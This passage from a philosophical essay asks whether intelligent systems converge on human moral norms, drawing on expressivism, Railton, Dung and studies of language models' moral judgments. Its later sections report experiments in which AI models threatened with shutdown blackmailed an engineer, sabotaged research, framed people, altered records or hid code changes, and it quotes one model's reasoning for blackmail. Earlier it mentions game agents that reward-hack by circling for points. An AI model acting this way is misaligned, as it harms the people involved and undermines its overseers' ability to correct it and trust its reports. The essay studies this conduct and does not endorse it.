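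Blackburn replies that a moral outlook can improve in ways other than becoming more coherent, such as by becoming more sympathetic. But an agent that sees no value in sympathy won't regard that as an improvement, and intelligence alone gives it no reason to. A critic of the orthogonality thesis therefore can't assume that every intelligent agent would discover moral truth as quasi-realists understand it.

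### What the word "mistaken" does

Not every expressivist would call such an agent mistaken. Lenman imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as strange and perhaps horrible. He doesn't want to say that they are wrong, only that they are "just very different". On his version of expressivism, someone who says that torture is wrong expresses unwillingness to accept, for their own moral community, any code that permits it. Human beings will never form a community with the Others, so he sees no point in condemning them. Their behaviour might horrify us as cancer and earthquakes do, but he doesn't count that horror as a moral reaction.

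Blackburn's theory allows for a harsher verdict. Maria is horrified by cruelty because of what its victims suffer, and victims in a remote galaxy suffer just as much. Lenman's view also seems less natural when the agent is nearby. Nobody will have to deal with the Others, but a paperclip maximiser on Earth would be trying to kill people who had every reason to object. Lenman could reply that people can't form a moral community with this machine either, and that moralising at it is as useless as moralising at an earthquake. But people who condemned the machine could still be talking to each other, for instance about whether anyone should build another one.

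Calling the machine mistaken is therefore useful even if it never listens. The speaker condemns its goal and refuses to give its judgments any weight in her own plans. She also has reason to stop the machine if she can. But calling it mistaken doesn't help her predict whether its goals will change. An engineer who discovers that the machine is mistaken about where to find wire can expect it to correct itself when it reaches an empty warehouse. If she tells it that killing people is wrong, however, it may understand exactly what she means and keep pursuing the same goal.

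## Might intelligent systems come to share human norms anyway?

A machine that understands "Killing people is wrong" and carries on killing may be possible but very unlikely. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that more or less any final goal *could* be combined with a high level of intelligence, so it might be true even if nearly every intelligent system came to share human norms.

Expressivism is a theory of what moral judgments are, so it doesn't predict whether intelligent systems will come to share human norms. But Gibbard and Blackburn also try to explain why humans make moral judgments at all. Both appeal to our ancestors' needs as social animals rather than to an ability to detect moral facts. A machine with similar needs might develop something like our norms.

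### Why human beings have norms

Gibbard's explanation in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* starts from coordination problems, in which the best thing for each person to do depends on what the others do, and there is more than one way for their actions to fit together. Suppose two hunters have killed a deer. They could halve it, or the one who threw the spear could take more. Either arrangement is better for both than a fight, but they will avoid a fight only if they expect the same arrangement. Emotions help keep a shared arrangement in place. A hunter who gets less than he expected will be angry, and if the other feels guilty and makes amends, the anger may subside before anyone gets hurt.

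Other animals can coordinate to some extent without talking, but language lets people discuss situations that aren't in front of them, such as what somebody should have done last week or what to do if strangers arrive. In these discussions people influence one another and demand consistency. A hunter who complained about a greedy companion yesterday will have trouble defending his own greed today. Gibbard thinks that both pressures push a group towards agreement, and that the capacity to accept norms evolved because groups that talk things through this way can coordinate better.

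Blackburn's account needs less special machinery. People have to compete and co-operate without constantly fighting, so something has to restrain their choices. Resentment of cheats and admiration for generous people provide some of that restraint, and natural selection and upbringing can explain why we have such attitudes. In *Ruling Passions*, he warns against inferring that people are selfish underneath from the fact that evolution favours whatever spreads their genes. A mother's love may exist because it helped her ancestors' genes to spread, but she wants her child to be well. If Blackburn is right, attitudes can be useful without being calculating, and a machine that came to care about people because co-operation benefited it might likewise care about them for their own sake.

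Neither story guarantees that the norms will be good. Gibbard's headhunters presumably co-ordinate well with one another, and a group of machines could agree on norms that did not protect humans.

The pressure on a machine would depend a good deal on its circumstances. A system that needs people's help, can't force them to give it, and will deal with them again has much the same reasons to seek agreement as the hunters did, while a system that can get whatever it wants by itself has few such reasons. Copies of a single system might already share a goal, so they would have less to negotiate. And if machines could inspect each other's programs, they could make credible promises without guilt or resentment to back them up.

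Even a machine that needed people might only pretend to accept their norms. A paperclip maximiser that depended on human suppliers would pay its bills and keep its promises as long as this produced more paperclips. In Gibbard's account, discussion changes what people accept as well as what they say. But a need to coordinate with people doesn't ensure that discussion would change what a machine accepts, because its designers might have built it so that conversation improved its predictions but never altered its goal.

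Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, doubts that the usual accounts of how human morality arose will explain a machine's, because a machine's moral capacities need not be connected with emotions or a social upbringing. That seems right about machines in general. But developers train current language models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of which consists of people criticising, excusing and arguing with each other. These models learn from the record of normative discussion without having had the needs that led people to start discussing norms.

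### Does learning require co-operation?

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton proposes that the ability to respond well to evidence may develop together with the ability to respond well to ethically relevant features, such as harm and unfairness. If so, removing the ethical ability from a highly intelligent system could seriously damage its ability to respond well to evidence.

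He starts with infants, who have to predict the people around them. A baby may begin by using her own mind as a model, but she will predict other people better once she can represent their goals and beliefs as different from hers. By about nine months, infants can work out what someone is trying to do. In their second year, they will help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without being promised anything. Three- and four-year-olds will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Some skills serve both prediction and ethics. For example, a child who can tell an accident from a deliberate shove can better predict what the other child will do next and better judge whether to blame him.

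Railton also thinks learning requires trust. An infant who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof they worked would never get the proof, because she would have to use her eyes to find it. A child who trusted nobody without evidence would likewise miss the experiences that could show her whom to trust. So children begin by trusting and co-operating, and become more selective as they learn. Adults still depend on trust, because most of what anyone knows comes from other people.

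His evidence from adults includes psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad consequences, even for themselves. He acknowledges that some manipulative people are clever and successful, but he thinks it takes more to build a community that gains knowledge than to exploit one. Self-driving cars that pooled what they learned, for instance, would become safer much faster than cars that each kept their data to gain an advantage.

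The evidence from psychopaths only weakly supports a claim about minds in general. A disorder that damages several abilities in human brains doesn't show that every possible mind needs all of them together, and a paperclip maximiser has no reason to be impulsive. The car example shows that co-operation is valuable, but a fleet of paperclip maximisers would have the same reason to pool their data, and they could trust each other completely while caring nothing for anyone else.

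Railton compares advanced AI systems to governments and corporations, which have their own goals and no feelings but can make and keep agreements. He thinks people might negotiate with artificial agents in a similar way. This offers some hope of living alongside such agents, but it doesn't require them to share our values, since a company can honour a contract with someone without caring about that person's welfare.

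Dung points out that, strictly speaking, Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since Railton doesn't claim that every possible route to superintelligence would produce a moral system. But if moral abilities came with intelligence by default, the thesis would support warnings about AI much less. Dung's main reply is that understanding morality doesn't bring the motivation to follow it.

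This reply doesn't fully answer Railton's proposal. He takes sensitivity to ethical concerns to include responding appropriately to them as well as detecting them, and he imagines artificial systems that give weight to other people's goals for their own sake. If a system couldn't become highly intelligent without doing that, its motives would be part of its intelligence.

Dung has a better answer. He says that a critic who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis must show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to doubt that systems need such goals. This kind of training teaches a system to behave in whatever ways earn a higher score, and developers can choose almost any scoring rule that rewards the system often enough. Programs trained to play video games have become very good at collecting points by going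 round in circles, which their developers didn't want.

A video game poses a much narrower range of problems than a superintelligence would face, and Dung leaves open whether developers could teach more general abilities with equally arbitrary rewards. Perhaps a system could learn some of them only by co-operating. But even then, it might keep the abilities after its goals had changed. A woman might learn chemistry because she wanted to cure diseases, then become bitter and use what she knew to poison people. The orthogonality thesis concerns the combination of knowledge and goals she ends up with, so it doesn't matter if someone who had wanted to poison people from the start would never have learned the chemistry.

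### Where reflection might end

Häggström reports a suggestion from Armstrong that intelligent systems might settle on one of a limited number of final goals. A system that reconsiders its goal may replace it with another, and may keep doing so until it reaches a goal that further reflection leaves unchanged. The orthogonality thesis suggests that almost any goal could be such a stopping point. If there were an objective morality that every intelligent agent discovered and obeyed, there would be only one. Armstrong's suggestion lies between these two possibilities.

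An intelligent system's goals might change until they settle into one of several stable sets, with its starting goals determining which one. If so, developers can't give a system just any lasting goal, but they can try to choose starting goals that lead to a good stable set. They would also need to know which sets are stable. Häggström also mentions the possibility that none are, in which case a reflective system would keep changing its goals forever.

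Expressivism doesn't settle how many stable sets of goals minds could reach through reflection, because that depends on how different minds change when they reflect. One factor is how settled a system's goals already are. A system with a precise final goal has reason to protect it, which would make even a bizarre goal stable. A system whose goals are vague or in conflict has more to work out, so argument and experience could change them a lot. Humans are mostly of this second kind. If future AI systems are too, they may be more likely than a paperclip maximiser to change their goals, though not necessarily for the better.

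Lu thinks that people and machines might come to agree on some moral questions because both can test their judgments against reasons and counterexamples. But a counterexample persuades only those who find its conclusion unacceptable. A story about a happy factory full of murdered people would trouble most human readers but wouldn't change a paperclip maximiser's judgments. Agreement is therefore more likely between systems that start with similar values.

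If the goals of intelligent systems eventually settled into one of a few stable sets, that would count against the orthogonality thesis only if the thesis were about lasting goals. A superintelligent system that pursued paperclips for a year and then changed its goal would still have combined high intelligence with that goal, and a year might be long enough to do terrible harm. Even if every system settled on the same goals, that would not by itself make those goals right.

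### Whose attitudes does a language model express?

Language models are the AI systems that most obviously take part in moral discussion. Developers first train them to predict text, then to act as assistants. If asked whether it is all right to blackmail a colleague, a model will almost certainly say no. An expressivist would take the same answer, given sincerely by a human being, to express an attitude against blackmail, but it is less obvious whether the model's answer expresses one.

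In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas argues that a language model expresses attitudes, but not its own. It has no inner life or commitments, so when it calls something unjust, it reproduces a statistical average of the attitudes in its training text. Dogkas calls this view "mechanical expressivism". He worries that people who rely on such systems for moral advice will lose touch with unusual and minority views, because averaging treats those views as noise.

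The name is slightly misleading, because Blackburn and Gibbard think that sincere speakers express their own attitudes. If the model has none, it is more like a newspaper that prints a reader's letter. An average also needn't be an attitude that anyone holds. If half of a town strongly supports hunting and half strongly opposes it, the average is indifference, which nobody in the town feels.

Lu also thinks that today's language models have no ethics of their own, but he describes what it would take for a future system to have one. It would have to meet three conditions:

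- It could work out moral principles for itself, and not just apply principles that its designers gave it.
- It would intend to do what it judged right, on the basis of those principles.
- It could examine its principles critically and revise them when they conflicted.

Lu states these conditions in terms of what a system can do, so they don't require it to be conscious. He compares two game-playing programs, Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and people explained its success by its enormous searches and the rules its designers had supplied. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players and found moves that surprised professionals, who then studied them. Lu thinks it became natural to credit AlphaGo with some insight into the game. If a machine's moral judgments were novel in the same way, and people could learn from them, the best explanation might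 be that the machine had an ethical outlook of its own.

His requirement that the principles should not come from outside is too strict if it excludes every value that someone was taught. Most people get many of their values from parents and teachers, and a woman whose parents punished her for lying may now hate lying as sincerely as anyone. The role her attitude plays now matters more than who first gave it to her. Similarly, a model's opposition to blackmail may be its own even if developers trained it to have that attitude.

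Lu thinks that non-cognitivism, as it stands, fits such machines badly, because a machine might meet all three conditions without having emotions or desires to express. He adds that standard cognitivism has a similar problem, because the machine might not have beliefs in the human sense.

This is a good objection to emotivism as an account of machine ethics, but it has less force against Gibbard's later theory. Lu describes a moral intention as a plan-like state that commits an agent to a course of action, and he thinks a machine could have one without feeling anything. Gibbard takes an "ought" judgment to be something close to this. Gibbard would have more trouble with judgments of *wrongness*, which involve plans to feel guilt and resentment. A machine without feelings could plan for human beings to feel guilty, but it could hardly plan to feel guilty itself.

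### What would count as having an attitude?

Correct moral sentences aren't enough to show that a model has moral attitudes, since an actor can recite them without meaning them. For Blackburn and Gibbard, an attitude is a state that guides what a person chooses, even when they lose something by it, and that affects how they respond to other people's conduct and what they will defend in discussion. So if a model were really against blackmail, we would expect it to turn down a chance to blackmail someone even when blackmail would help it finish a task, when nobody had mentioned ethics, and when the instructions used unfamiliar words.

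A single failure wouldn't prove that a system lacked such an attitude. Milgram's volunteers gave shocks they disapproved of giving. Good behaviour isn't conclusive either, because a system with quite different goals might behave well while it thought someone was watching. The evidence has to come from patterns of conduct across many situations, which most tests of models' morals don't measure.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts on cases, and 52 compared the answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of volunteers. Only 33 also asked for justifications, and 28 checked whether a model gave consistent answers. In 66 papers the cases were fixed in advance, so the model couldn't affect what happened next. Just one paper gave models a raw stream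 of information from which they had to pick out what mattered morally.

A model could do very well on most of these tests without its verdicts influencing its actions. Snoswell and colleagues write that current models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. Their survey can't establish this by itself, because so few of the tests measured behaviour, but they also cite separate research on alignment failures. They see the gap as an opportunity, because developers might use a model's good judgment to train better behaviour.

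Sometimes the general values a model endorses barely predict its judgments about particular cases. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research review from MINT Lab, Kilov and Lazar's group, describes a 2024 experiment in which Nunes and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 about both. In humans, endorsed values account for 17% to 38% of the variation in judgments about cases. In the models, they accounted for 1% to 10%. Those models are now old, and the experiment tested only what they said, not how they acted. But if a person's professed love of loyalty didn't help you predict which betrayals bothered them, you would wonder whether they cared about loyalty at all.

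MINT Lab also describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues in 2025. On standard moral examples, language models generally did better than non-expert humans. The researchers then wrote new cases that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people. Standard examples may make the task easier for a model by showing it which details matter.

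### Do more capable models move towards us?

If intelligence pushed systems towards human norms, we might expect larger and more capable models to give more human answers. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared 21 models from six developers with a representative sample of Americans, using 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company has done. The models rated how wrong the behaviour was from 0 to 4.

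The models ranked kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people. On average they were harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. The biggest difference was over loyalty. For almost all the developers, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller and older ones.

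This result fits poorly with Dogkas's view that models reflect average opinion, although the average American isn't the average author of a model's training text. It also doesn't support the idea that greater capability brings models closer to ordinary human judgment. The models give more weight to suffering and less to obedience than people do, which an optimist could call an improvement. Models from the same developer tended to resemble each other, which suggests that the developers' training choices may be responsible, but Kirgis acknowledges that his data can't identify the cause. He also measured only ratings, so a model that called cruelty extremely wrong might still have acted cruelly.

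### From talk to conduct

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested conduct more directly by putting models in fictional situations where doing something plainly wrong would let them reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes chose to blackmail the engineer.

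One of the models that blackmailed Kyle wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then reasoned that the stakes were high because decommissioning would stop it from serving its goal. It applied the word "blackmail" to its own plan, but whatever attitude it had to blackmail didn't stop it from carrying the plan out.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to change this behaviour by giving Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

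| Extra training | Tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with such reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

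The first set of examples made surprisingly little difference, although each showed an assistant doing the right thing in a situation much like the test. Adding ethical reasoning helped far more. The most efficient examples were conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, even though these were the least like the test. They made the model much less likely to misbehave when it faced a dilemma itself, and it also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

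Gibbard thinks that people accept norms partly by discussing cases that don't involve them, and here practice in discussing other people's choices seems to have affected the model's own. This is some evidence that the model learned more than a set of approved sentences. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

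Other results suggest that the attitude, if it is one, can be fragile. In a test involving cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to commit sabotage when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AI systems behave. They also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems, and the most successful mixture cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But models trained on such documents still answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, whereas a person's moral convictions don't normally depend on which name other people use for them.

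Good conduct in one test also doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in a test resembling situations it had trained on, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Newer case studies from Anthropic describe simulated jobs in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf.

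Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training *can* carry over, as the results on ethical advice show, but Lindsey's account suggests that this is far from automatic. Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, researchers will find it harder to tell whether a model rejected blackmail because it objected to blackmail or because it expected to get caught, and they may have to look inside the model to find out.

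These experiments suggest that the links between a model's capability, its moral talk and its conduct are contingent. Developers can strengthen the link between talk and conduct by choosing different training text, but a change as trivial as a different name can break it. The improvements came from deliberate work by people who wanted Claude to behave well. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether similar methods could make a model pursue paperclips consistently, but nothing in their results suggests that only good values can carry over from a model's advice to its actions.

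Even much more encouraging results than these couldn't refute the orthogonality thesis. If every model ever tested behaved perfectly, that would show something about those models and the people who trained them, but a different design or kind of training might still produce a system with monstrous goals. To rule that out, a critic would need an argument that no such system could exist. Bad behaviour can support the thesis more directly, because whatever actually happens is possible. But a model with an average misconduct rate of 22% isn't yet an example of a superintelligence with a monstrous final goal, and it may have no single final goal at all.
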